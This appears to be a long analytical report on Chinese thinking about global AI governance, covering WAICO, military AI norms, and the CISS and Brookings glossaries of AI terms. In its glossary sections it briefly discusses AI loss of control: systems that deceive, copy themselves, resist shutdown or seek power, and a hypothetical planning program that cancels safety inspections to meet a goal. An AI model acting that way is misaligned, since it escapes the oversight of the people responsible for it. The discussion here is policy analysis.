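Huang (黄, 2019) set out the reasoning early, in *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* ("AI and International Relations over the Next Decade"). AI depends on chips, algorithms and data, which are expensive and improve quickly, so the leaders may keep extending their lead until they have nearly everything. Huang expects this "intelligence gap" (智能鸿沟) to become a new source of inequality between states. Automation could stop poor countries from industrialising in the usual way, by selling cheap labour. Strong armies will be more willing to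 attack weak ones if they lose machines instead of soldiers. Weak governments can do little about foreign propaganda bots except cut their networks off from the world. States that feel vulnerable in these ways also have more reason to want nuclear weapons.

Much of this assumes that Western governments want to fight and only need a cheaper way to do it. Huang's own figures are also awkward for China, because they suggest that it gains more from the gap than anyone. In a forecast by the consultancy PwC, AI's gains by 2030 are worth 26.4 percent of GDP in China, 14.5 percent in North America and less than 6 percent in Africa and Latin America.

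Xiao Xi of Jilin University gives a narrower and stronger example, which AI Safety in China summarises. Developing countries struggle to get access to biological databases that matter for safety. A health ministry that can't compare a suspicious sample with known pathogens will be slow to raise the alarm, so unequal access also endangers rich countries, where the outbreak may spread.

Rules can widen the gap. A standard may require tests that only large companies can afford, or may define "unsafe" to cover what its drafters' rivals do. Chinese scholars call the power to set such terms 话语权 (huayuquan), roughly "discourse power".

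### Competing norms for military AI

In their survey, Zhu and colleagues consider which international norms for military AI might prevail. Arms control scholars want the great powers to negotiate limits, as they did for nuclear weapons. Campaigners want to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Engineers have tried to influence the technology from inside companies. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse.

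Zhu and colleagues find a weakness in each approach. The campaigners' model is the treaty against landmines, but everyone knew what a landmine was, and photographs of victims had turned the public against the weapon. There is no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, nobody has documented a humanitarian disaster caused by one, and armies expect more from such weapons than they did from mines. The engineers will probably split, because some will build weapons out of patriotism or for money. The great powers can promise restraint and publish principles partly to escape moral pressure.

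Zhu and colleagues conclude that no approach will dominate soon. They argue that without an agreed definition, a hasty ban would hold back civilian AI and the growth of the digital economy. They would rather governments agree on particular situations, such as an AI weapon attacking troops near a dam and flooding the towns below.

Zhu and colleagues' picture of overlapping efforts is close to Lu Chuanying's idea of a regime complex, though they write of "paths" and "networks". Georgia, for example, signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy in September 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2026 it also signed the agreement for a new AI organisation that China had proposed. Neither body has authority over the other. This arrangement gives governments a choice, but it favours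 those that can afford to send experts to every meeting.

### "Soft rules"

Zhu Rongsheng took a more combative line in a CISS report with Su Shi, *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends in the Global Governance of AI Security"). Zhu and Su (2023) argue that the United States and Europe use "soft rules", meaning non-binding principles and good practices, to gain an advantage. They compare the OECD (whose members are mostly rich countries), the G20, and the Global Partnership on AI (which France and Canada proposed). The G7 countries, Australia and India are at the core of these forums, while China and Russia take part only in the G20's AI principles. The G20 took those principles from the OECD, and Zhu and Su write that the OECD text had much the same tone as an American executive order.

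Their most telling evidence concerns the Global Partnership. The United States opposed it at first, fearing that cautious rules would slow technology. A French minister, Cédric O, argued that Western countries needed common rules if they didn't want to adopt the Chinese model of using AI to control people. Rivalry with China therefore helped create the forum, but the episode doesn't show Western countries planning rules together, since the French wanted rules and had to persuade the Americans. China also belongs to the G20, so it had a say in adopting the principles even if it had none in drafting the original.

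Zhu and Su make a less familiar argument about whether small countries can know that their weapons work. Azerbaijan could buy the drones that helped it win control of the air over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Checking whether a target-recognition system works is harder, because it takes large amounts of good battlefield data, and great powers can collect far more of that than small countries can. A small country may therefore own weapons with faults it can't find, which is a security problem under almost any definition. China is one of the strong countries here too, since Zhu and Su list it with the United States, the European Union and Britain as the source of most AI research papers.

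Zhu and Su wrote just after a summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023, where more than 60 countries endorsed a call to action. They noticed that delegates talked more about regulating behaviour than about limiting weapons, and suspected that technologically advanced countries wanted to secure their lead before agreeing to any limits. They also conceded that the United States had more advanced technology, more experience managing it and more use of it in combat, and so could write rules for its forces before any other country, including its allies. This was their reply to an American official who had complained that China published no procedures for keeping its military AI safe. It may explain why China had fewer procedures, but it doesn't explain why China did not publish the ones it had.

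### The Shanghai Institutes' plan for China

In October 2023 the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Building International Rules for AI Development"), by Lu, Tian and colleagues (2023). They write that the United Nations is trying to lead, rich countries are trying to monopolise the rules, and developing countries hardly take part. They know the Western safety literature, and their chapter on technical safety covers alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities and the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

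They name three Chinese values for governing AI. The first is safe and orderly development, and they add that regulation must not hold back technical and industrial progress. The second is "responsible AI", which covers ethics, privacy, human control and clear liability. The third is open exchange, with respect for each country's way of governing AI.

Little of this is distinctively Chinese. Zhu and Su accuse Washington of using the same phrase, "responsible AI", to gain discourse power. The priority given to development is more informative, because it determines what should happen when the values conflict. Lu and colleagues call for balance, but if a safety rule would delay a useful product by two years, a regulator who is not allowed to sacrifice industrial progress would have little freedom to impose it.

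These scholars want China to work mainly through the UN, help poorer countries adopt AI, and set up dialogues on stability with the United States and other technological powers. They call China the main representative of developing countries in making the rules. They also say it should compete for the leading role in writing them, which is close to what they criticise the West for doing. They describe the Hague summit in two ways, first as part of a Western attempt to control the rules, partly because Russia was not invited, and later as a model of cooperation, because China and the United States both signed the summit's statement.

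Their last and most surprising recommendation is that large technology companies become the "main force" (主力) in making international rules, since these companies own most of the technology and know its risks best. This seems hard to reconcile with a process centred on the UN, where governments vote and the poorest countries have no such companies.

### Dong Ting's governance laboratories

Zhu and Lu both hope for broader agreement eventually, but Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, thinks a single framework for AI risk is "neither achievable nor necessary". Scientists and officials keep agreeing that AI may threaten human survival, but they still compete once they return home. Dong attributes this to a competition to define AI risk, which is possible because nobody can prove which risk is the greatest. In Dong's account, talk of existential risk from frontier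 models makes American companies look indispensable, because only they can control what they have built. Talk of ethics favours Europe, which has experience in regulating data, and China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance.

Dong therefore proposes "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries try different rules and learn from the results. The idea works well for rules such as those on labelling AI-generated images. If China makes labels compulsory and another country leaves them to companies, researchers can compare how many fakes go unlabelled in each, and most of the harm falls on the country with the worse system.

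Letting each country set its own rules works badly when one laboratory's failure harms other countries. Zheng Lefeng expects terrorists to look for the least regulated system, so one country's loose rules would endanger the others, which would recognise the danger too late. Dong insists that contingency plans and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks, but doesn't say who would enforce them across borders. The results would also be hard to judge. If governments choose definitions of risk that favour themselves, they will probably define success the same way.

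### From an initiative to an organisation

The official texts make the case for development in more general terms. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. In 2024 the UN adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI. China sponsored one, with US support, that urged richer countries to help close the gap with poorer ones. The United States sponsored the other, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with Chinese support. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks take the two resolutions as a sign that the two governments' interests may partly converge.

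In July 2025 China issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A foreign ministry official, Ma Zhaoxu, said the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, as reported in Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. WAICO's aims include wider access to AI technology and services, according to the RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

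Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, among them China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres, who attended the next day's conference and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Fudan CGAIG's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatories on 30 and 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, which brings the total to at least 37. The foreign ministry was then still promising to get the organisation running soon, and the announcements up to August describe signatures but no work. At the end of 2026, WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters city and members, but no public record of work.

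The new body doesn't quite match what Lu and colleagues recommended. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, so it is separate from the UN. It also does poorly on the test that Zhu and Su applied to Western forums. China proposed it and will host it, and none of the 14 signatories named in these announcements is a G7 member. Its open membership distinguishes it from a closed club, but rich democracies may stay away for the same reason that China distrusts the OECD.

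### Frontier risk at the United Nations

Chinese proposals on development and Western proposals on catastrophic risk usually appear in separate documents. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led an expert report that combines the two, from the World Internet Conference of November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, because only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border safety tests of frontier models, they want the UN to bring in the rest.

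Under their proposal, governments would first agree on which uncontrollable risks could threaten human survival, and jointly restrict the use of AI in work on missiles and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would share testing tools and platforms, so that a warning in one country reached the others. When someone identified a catastrophic risk, emergency protocols could require laboratories to suspend an experiment or companies to withdraw a model.

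Shared testing addresses Zhu and Su's worry about knowledge. A health ministry in a country with no AI laboratory could use the common platform to check a foreign model before using it in hospitals, instead of relying on the seller. The emergency protocols are much harder to arrange because the most dangerous experiments will probably take place in the United States or China, and either country can veto a binding order from the Security Council. A UN body could still issue a warning, but the two governments would have to decide for themselves whether to stop the experiments.

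### Do the scholars only repeat the government?

A sceptic could read much of this literature as a restatement of official policy. The Shanghai Institutes say their purpose is to serve the decisions of the Party and government. Lu and colleagues derive their "Chinese values" largely from government documents, and they praise five principles that China had put to the Security Council that July as a full expression of those values. At Fudan, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a Chinese policy document as the starting point for their review of world AI governance, titled *全球人工智能治理趋势:《人工智能全球治理行动计划》以来的观察* ("Trends in Global AI Governance: Observations since the Action Plan").

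The objection is right about these scholars' goals, since none of them doubts that China should have more influence or criticises a Chinese policy by name. It is less accurate about their analysis. Lu and colleagues say that developing countries are weak in rule-making partly because they lack the motivation and awareness to take part, which is not how Chinese diplomats talk to them. Zhu and Su admit that the United States leads in rules for military AI. They also cite a 2021 Ipsos poll in which 42 percent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 55 percent of Americans.

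Dong goes furthest, listing China's position as one of several self-serving stories. Beijing presents its proposals as what the whole world needs, a claim that is hard to sustain if every definition of risk serves somebody's interests. Dong first published the essay in China Daily, a state newspaper, so this much independence is evidently acceptable, at least in English.

The World Internet Conference experts also differ from at least one part of the state on loss of control. Zeng Yi and the others wanted international procedures ready for it. In the same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, gave loss of control a "medium-low" priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

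### The "AI cold war" and everyone else

Chinese officials often accuse Washington of a "cold war mentality". The researchers He and Heeks examined the related phrase "AI cold war", which they trace to a 2018 article in Wired magazine. They searched two academic databases and reviewed 62 publications, along with major policy documents. Critics in this literature argue that the phrase exaggerates China's abilities, that American technology companies use it to resist regulation and win government money, and that it could help bring about the conflict it describes. The phrase also damages joint research and feeds suspicion of Asian scientists.

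Su and Jia would agree with most of this, and so would Zhu. But He and Heeks blame Beijing as well as Washington. They cite Zeng Jinghan on the Chinese government's own securitisation of AI, and suggest that Beijing's complaints about cold war thinking have probably helped to spread the phrase.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a count in which the United States had produced 61 notable machine-learning models and China 15 to show that critics think the threat is exaggerated. The latest publications in their review are from 2024, before DeepSeek's success, which they discuss separately, and well before the CNAS count of strong Chinese open models. A review of what people write about a rivalry also can't establish how dangerous the rivalry is.

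Their more lasting objection is that the phrase leaves out most of the world. South Korea is building its own "sovereign AI" and offering the approach to countries wary of both powers. The African Union has adopted a continental AI strategy. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations agreed in 2024 to cooperate on AI with both China and the United States, and several of its members have since signed the WAICO agreement.

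He and Heeks treat these governments as having strategies of their own, whereas Lu and colleagues treat them mainly as countries that China should represent. The two views are compatible if the governments want to be represented. But He and Heeks found little research on how the global South sees the contest between the two powers, so there is little evidence on whether they do.

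## Two glossaries of AI terms: how Chinese and American experts define the same words

International rules on AI depend on terms such as "autonomous weapon" and "loss of control", which two governments can understand differently even when they sign the same text. CISS and Brookings have brought Chinese and American experts together for unofficial talks since 2019, and the experts met this problem early. Without shared definitions, they could not be sure what the other side was saying. Each team then wrote its own glossary.

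By February 2023 the Chinese experts had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, with a "joint interpretation" of 25, according to CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the talks. In Munich in February 2024 the teams discussed the first six: autonomous weapons systems, weapons systems in general, unmanned systems, lethality, autonomy and automation, and human-machine interaction. Both glossaries came out that August, the American one from Brookings (2024) and the Chinese one as CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Fourteen people worked on the Chinese text, including two scholars from the National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels.

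The teams then moved from weapons to risks. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they put forward 20 terms about AI risk in Munich in February 2025, and that each side defined nine of them. Both sides published those definitions in March, and each released one more on 20 January 2026. The Chinese release, CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is a bilingual report by the military lawyer Li Qiang on the term "loss of control". Brookings does not specify which term it added that day, but its list of risk terms now has ten entries, including "loss of control", so the two teams almost certainly released the same one. The teams discussed the term in Munich three weeks later, according to CISS (2026). Xiao and colleagues count three sets of definitions published by each side by June 2026.

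### Why there are two glossaries

The teams had a precedent for writing a single text. China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022. At a public discussion in January 2025, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian said the nuclear glossary had taken ten years of difficult talks and saw it as encouragement for a joint glossary on AI. China Daily's report on the event, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), calls the AI project a "shared glossary". But the teams published two separate documents, and neither marks any definition as common to both.

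In Munich the teams chose to compare the definitions their governments' agencies had published rather than look for the "lowest common denominator", according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. This makes sense for unofficial talks, because a professor in Beijing cannot change the Chinese military's definitions, and the Chinese side would learn little about what American officers mean from a compromise that no American officer uses. Comparing was also faster than the ten years the nuclear powers needed. Dong Ting, who joined the terminology group in 2023, thinks it creates "conceptual meeting points", where experts can see how and why their perceptions of risk differ.

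However, the published glossaries do little to explain why the definitions differ. They contain definitions and footnotes, and readers have to find the differences themselves. They are also not agreements that the two governments could sign. Each team chose which documents to quote and wrote its own definition where it found none, so an entry may reflect a drafter's choice more than a national position.

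These are the two sides' entries for four terms, in paraphrase:

| Term | American team | Chinese team |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | A weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator can override it. *Source: Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023)* | No single definition. Such weapons are "unacceptable" if they have five listed traits and "acceptable" if they always stay under human control. *Source: China's 2022 working paper for UN weapons talks* |
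| Meaningful human control | Operators make conscious decisions and know enough about the target, weapon and situation to act lawfully. Design, testing and training ensure effective control. *Source: a 2015 paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre* | Humans confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as verifying the target, aiming, and just before the strike. *Source: the team's own understanding of a scholarly term* |
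| Controllability | The ability to understand, regulate and manage how an AI system makes decisions and what it produces. *No source given* | Human judgement at every stage from research to use, so that people can direct, supervise, suspend or stop the system, with a human finally responsible. *No source given* |
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it is misaligned or can deceive, improve or copy itself. *No source given* | An AI system does not operate according to the objectives humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. *Source: the team's synthesis, mainly from the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* |

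### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Autonomous weapons are hard to define because autonomy comes in degrees. A weapon may, for example, steer itself while a person chooses the target. The Pentagon defines them by one function, selecting and attacking targets without further human action. The definition doesn't imply that such weapons are wrong, and the directive that contains it permits them if commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

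The Chinese entry is mainly about which weapons to prohibit. An unacceptable weapon can kill, works without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once activated, kills regardless of circumstances and targets, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expected. The text appears to require all five traits together:

*unacceptable = lethal AND fully autonomous AND unstoppable AND indiscriminate AND self-evolving*

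Each added condition narrows the ban. Hardly any general would want a weapon that met all five, since it might attack the army that launched it. And international humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so China could support this ban without giving up much.

Suppose a drone circles over a battlefield for hours, looks for air-defence vehicles and attacks them without human approval, although its operator can call it back. Under the American definition, it is an autonomous weapon. Under the Chinese one, it is not an unacceptable weapon, because the operator can stop it, it attacks only one kind of target and it doesn't learn. If the two presidents promised never to deploy "autonomous weapons", an American lawyer using the Pentagon's definition would conclude that the promise banned the drone, while a Chinese lawyer who took the promise to mean only the unacceptable kind would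 conclude that the drone was allowed.

Now suppose the enemy jams the radio link, and the drone's designers have programmed it to continue without one. Nobody can recall it, so it isn't under constant human control and cannot be "acceptable". But it still attacks only air defences and doesn't learn, so it isn't "unacceptable" either. An army that expects jamming has good reason to want weapons like this, which fit neither Chinese category.

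CISS justifies avoiding a broader ban by quoting the working paper's argument that autonomy at one stage of an attack need not make the attack indiscriminate, and that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence and restrict peaceful technology. CISS adds that a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern. The American definition would also exclude a drone that only takes photographs, because it doesn't attack anything.

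### Two tests of human control

Neither team treats "meaningful human control" as an official term. CISS notes that scholars coined it, and the American team took its definition from a think-tank paper because the Pentagon uses a phrase about human judgement instead.

The American definition is about how well people make decisions, while the Chinese one is about when they make them. For example, an officer might have to approve 80 targets in an hour. That leaves 45 seconds for each, enough time to press a button to verify the target and again before the strike, but not to study the evidence. This would meet the Chinese definition, read literally, because a human confirms every step, but not the American one, because the officer knows too little to judge whether the strikes are lawful.

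In another case, a well-trained captain establishes that the only vessels in an area are enemy missile boats, then releases a weapon that chooses among them by itself. This arguably meets the American definition, because the captain has made an informed decision about a weapon the crew understands. But nobody confirms the particular boat before the strike, so it doesn't meet the Chinese definition.

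Some Chinese experts care about more than whether a human presses the button. Sun Chenghao, who worked on the Chinese glossary, warned in a joint paper with Xiao and two Americans that human control often amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". Sun wants proof that the control is real, and would presumably side with the American definition in the case of the hurried officer. A negotiator could combine the two definitions by requiring informed decisions at named points in an attack. This rule would be stricter than either definition, and perhaps too strict for either military to accept.

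### Controllability

The American team separates "controllability" from "governability", a Pentagon principle that includes detecting unintended behaviour and being able to switch a system off. CISS's 2024 entry on controllability, which it also calls "human control", includes being able to switch a system off and adds legal responsibility.

Suppose a military uses a model to search satellite images for missile launchers. Nobody can explain why it picks one image over another, but its operators can switch it off, and a specific colonel supervises it and is accountable for its use. The model is controllable by CISS's definition, but by the American definition it is governable and probably not controllable, because its operators don't understand how it selects images.

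The disagreement is partly about labels, since CISS also asks for understandable decisions, but in separate entries on transparency and explainability. Still, an American who hears that a Chinese early-warning system is "controllable" may wrongly assume that engineers can explain its alarms. The American entry dates from March 2025, seven months after the Chinese one, so the Chinese entry may not be the team's final definition.

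### Losing control

Li Qiang found no established Chinese definition of loss of control for AI, so he looked up "control" in dictionaries and a textbook on military command, and treated loss of control as its opposite. Writers in English have done little better. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even people who discuss the danger at length seldom define control, and they propose basing the definition on whether people can set goals and achieve them.

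The two teams differ over the first half of the Chinese definition, in which CISS counts a system as out of control once it departs from the intended objective, even if people can still stop it. The American definition requires that people have lost the ability to direct or oversee the system.

Suppose a navy tells a supply-planning program to deliver spare parts faster, and the program does so by cancelling safety inspections. An officer notices the same afternoon and turns the program off. Under CISS's definition, the navy lost control of the program for a few hours, whereas under the American definition, the program malfunctioned but the navy never lost control of it.

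This would matter if the two governments agreed to tell each other about every "loss of control". Beijing might report dozens of incidents like this one while Washington reported none. Chinese officials could then suspect that the Americans were hiding accidents, and American officials could conclude that Chinese systems were unusually dangerous.

The Chinese entry for loss of control, 失控 (shikong), is also broader than the American one. Under its definition, CISS lists loss of control over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremists might get from a model. If a chatbot explains to a terrorist how to make a nerve agent, the knowledge is out of control in CISS's sense, even though the chatbot did what its user asked. Western safety researchers would call this misuse, and the American definition covers only control over the AI system.

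Even here, the definitions don't divide strictly by country. Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation, wrote in the paper with Sun and Xiao that the two countries should cooperate on catastrophic "loss of control" scenarios. His first example was people outside governments using advanced models to build weapons, which fits the Chinese report better than the American glossary.

CISS quotes a scenario from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, in which an AI suddenly becomes far more intelligent, acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for power. Li sensibly leaves self-awareness, which nobody knows how to test for, out of the definition. Engineers can test whether a model copies itself or resists shutdown.

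Li also borrows two standards from international law that courts have used to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's actions. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li suggests replacing "armed group" with "AI system". If a ministry built a fleet of patrol drones and planned their routes, and one attacked a fishing boat without orders, the ministry would have had overall control but not effective control.

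The broader standard would make it harder for a government to escape blame by saying the machine acted alone. But a ministry could have overall control of a drone fleet in this legal sense while the drones ignored every order to return, which is a loss of control by Li's own definition. Diplomats would need separate terms for responsibility for a system and the ability to stop it.

### Putting a number on catastrophe

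The American team defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of a country's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. It defines an existential risk by the same thresholds, applied to the whole world. Both definitions cite a book by Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith about American defence planning in the 1960s, when the Pentagon used similar figures to calculate how much of the Soviet Union its nuclear retaliation had to be able to destroy. The definitions are a clear example of Su and Jia's point that nuclear thinking has been carried over to AI.

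The thresholds produce some odd results. An AI-assisted epidemic that permanently harmed 40 million Americans, about 12 percent of the population, would not be catastrophic unless it also shut down half the country's infrastructure. An event that harmed 1.7 billion people would be existential, although most of humanity would be unhurt. Western AI safety researchers usually use "existential" only for human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so the American experts' definition differs from theirs as well as from the Chinese one.

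Chinese officials use looser language. The framework that CISS quotes warns, without giving numbers, of uncontrolled risks that could threaten "the survival and development of humanity". An AI failure that ruined the economies of several poor countries for a generation might threaten development without reaching the American threshold for an existential risk. The Chinese phrase was meant as a policy warning, not a measurement. But if an agreement required action against "existential" risks, American officials could say that a risk had not reached their threshold, while Chinese officials would have no threshold to check it against.

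### Translation, doctrine and interest

Some of the differences come from translation. In American usage, a "decision point" is a moment and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision. CISS found no exact Chinese equivalent, so it defined the whole process of decision-making, in which a commander receives orders, works out what superiors intend and judges the situation. If a treaty banned AI from "decision points", an American would apply the ban to particular moments, while a Chinese officer might apply it to all the staff work that leads up to them. *Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which probably explains why CISS, in its English version, asks for autonomous weapons to be used "safely" in one entry and to be "secure" in another. A careful interpreter could resolve most of these problems with a footnote.

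Some differences come from law and doctrine, and a footnote can't remove them because officials have to follow those texts. The American definition of an unmanned system excludes missiles and artillery. CISS's is otherwise almost the same but doesn't mention this exclusion. Kahl has proposed that the two militaries notify each other of exercises involving drone swarms and other autonomous systems. If they extended this to all "unmanned systems", a cruise missile test would arguably count under the Chinese definition but not the American one. American documents also differ on this point. The exclusion comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the American team acknowledges in a footnote that the Pentagon's dictionary classes guided missiles as unmanned vehicles.

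The American team defines "strategic stability", another doctrinal term, as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. Ding and Jiang's article on American military AI uses a definition that covers nuclear first strikes and arms races. Two countries that are rapidly building warheads but have no reason to attack each other are stable under the American definition but not under Ding and Jiang's.

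The influence of interests is hardest to prove, because experts rarely state their motives. The clearest sign is CISS's entry on transparency, under which people should be able to understand an AI system's decisions and use of data, but transparency "shall not be harmful to national interests". A government could therefore refuse to explain an AI-assisted missile warning and still claim to be transparent. The American definition has no such exception, but it comes from a draft civilian standard and describes transparency as the extent to which information is available, which can be very small. The Pentagon also keeps secrets, so the difference may only be that the Chinese text states the exception openly.

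China's official doctrine treats only a narrow class of weapons as unacceptable, and that class excludes most of the weapons China might want to build. Dong argued in the essay on AI's greatest risk that countries promote definitions of risk that suit them, and the same reasoning applies to definitions of weapons. The American government has also opposed a general ban on autonomous weapons, and it benefits from a definition that doesn't class them as unacceptable.

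### When the same word hides a disagreement

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) argue that China, the United States and the European Union use the same vocabulary for different things, which they call "structural incommensurability". They analysed policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

Guo and Zhang counted which words appear within 15 words of each other and scored each pair by how far this exceeds chance:

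*score = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x,y)*

Here *p(x)* and *p(y)* are the shares of 15-word passages that contain each word, and *p(x,y)* is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. In the European texts, the word most strongly associated with "safety" is "health" (0.52). In the American texts, it is "robustness" (0.38). In the Chinese texts, the word most strongly associated with *anquan* is "stability" (稳定, 0.24).

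These results support the idea that officials have different things in mind when they talk about AI safety, but a score of 0.24 is a fairly weak link. In a hypothetical case where *anquan* appears in 20 percent of passages and "stability" in 2 percent, the two would appear together in 0.4 percent by chance. If they actually appeared together in 1 percent, two and a half times as often, the score would be about 0.2. The choice of documents also affects the results. Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content will put "content" and "labelling" near the centre of the network, just as a law on product certification will favour words about certificates.

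Experts on both sides can describe the radar-hunting drone, agree on everything it does and say which definitions it meets. They disagree about what to call it and whether to permit it. That disagreement is serious, but each side can understand it, so "incommensurable" is also too strong a word for what the two teams found in military affairs.

Chinese and American experts sometimes define a term the same way but use it for different purposes, which a glossary would not show. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), a comparison of documents from both countries, found this with "interpretability", the ability to understand how a model reaches its output. Western documents tend to present interpretability as a way to make AI safer, while Chinese documents tend to present the lack of it as a risk. When an American proposes an "interpretability project",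 they may have a promising tool in mind, while a Chinese colleague may be thinking of an unsolved problem.

Vague terms can also be useful. Two governments that cannot agree on how many seconds an officer needs to judge a target might still both promise "human control", and that promise could restrain them in obvious cases, such as a machine launching a nuclear missile. If they insisted on an exact definition, they might make no promise at all. But vagueness becomes dangerous in a crisis, when officials have to decide within minutes whether the other side has broken its promise.

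The differences between the glossaries strengthen the case for communicating in crises through the short factual messages that Qi Haotian proposed. If Washington reported that a drone had stopped responding to recall orders at 14:20, Beijing would not need to know whether the Americans call this a loss of control. Kahl has suggested going further and agreeing on definitions of a few dangerous acts, such as the accidental disruption of another country's military systems. Jointly drafting a short list like that is more realistic than drafting a whole dictionary.

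The teams could also apply their existing definitions to the same cases. They already use written scenarios designed by Jacquelyn Schneider, an American specialist in war games, in which the accident could have happened to either country. If each team separately recorded whether a scenario involved an autonomous weapon or a loss of control, and they then compared answers, they would soon find out which differences in wording matter. Artificial general intelligence would be a good term to define next. The participants have noticed that the Chinese are more sceptical about when or whether it will arrive, but the term has no entry in the American glossary or in CISS's 2024 glossary.

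## From unofficial dialogue to government talks, 2019 to 2026

The glossaries came out of an unofficial dialogue that is older than any official Chinese-American talks on AI. Brookings and CISS held the first round in October 2019, when the two governments hardly discussed the subject. In 2026 the two presidents discussed it at three meetings in seven months. Some members of the dialogue claim part of the credit for what the presidents have agreed, but this is hard to prove.

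### How the dialogue works

Xiao Qian traces the idea to July 2019, when a forum that Tsinghua hosts held a special session on AI. People from Brookings then asked Fu Ying whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security, Xiao recalled at a public discussion that Brookings transcribed in January 2025. Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, said that talk of an arms race had grown after AlphaGo, and that he feared such a race could lead to a conflict neither side wanted. He also cited nuclear history, saying that norms against proliferation began between two rivals and then spread to other countries.

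The Minderoo Foundation, the charity of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, pays for the dialogue. The teams met online during the pandemic and otherwise meet in third countries, lately on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference. They had held 11 rounds by January 2025 and 14 by June 2026. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Xiao draws on a pool of more than 20 Chinese experts, not all of whom attend every round.

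The teams published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole thinks reduced the pressure on them. He also gives some credit to dinners and side conversations, because the members already knew one another when the pandemic forced them online. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. American officers who believe the Chinese don't understand these failures will expect China to deploy untested systems, and will be tempted to skip tests themselves to keep up. A Chinese memo that describes the failures correctly weakens that excuse for skipping tests. However, it shows only what the Chinese experts know, and the Chinese army may still skip the tests.

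The teams also work through hypothetical crises, and these have included nuclear ones since the first attempt. Either side may write the scenario. When they meet in person, they split into mixed teams so that Chinese and American players have to manage an accident together. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs many of the scenarios, thinks each side's choice of scenario shows what it fears most.

Politics outside the talks has done much to determine how fast they progress. Xiao said in 2025 that every new round of sanctions made the talks harder. David Edelman of the American team said in the Brookings Institution's July podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that the dialogue rests on "mutual interest" because the two governments don't trust each other. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, described progress as jagged, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing before one achieves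 a good deal. He has also met officials who doubt that people outside government can contribute anything.

Another obstacle is that the members can say little about their own armed forces. When a journalist asked in 2025 how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, Schneider replied that nobody on the panel could speak for either one. She added that the US government had published its policies on military AI and that the Americans were still waiting for Chinese equivalents.

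### The official record

Officials of the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sun Chenghao of CISS, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, calls the meeting a cautious but meaningful step. Hass calls it "shambolic". He says the diplomats had not prepared it, and the two sides arrived with different ideas about the agenda and what they could achieve.

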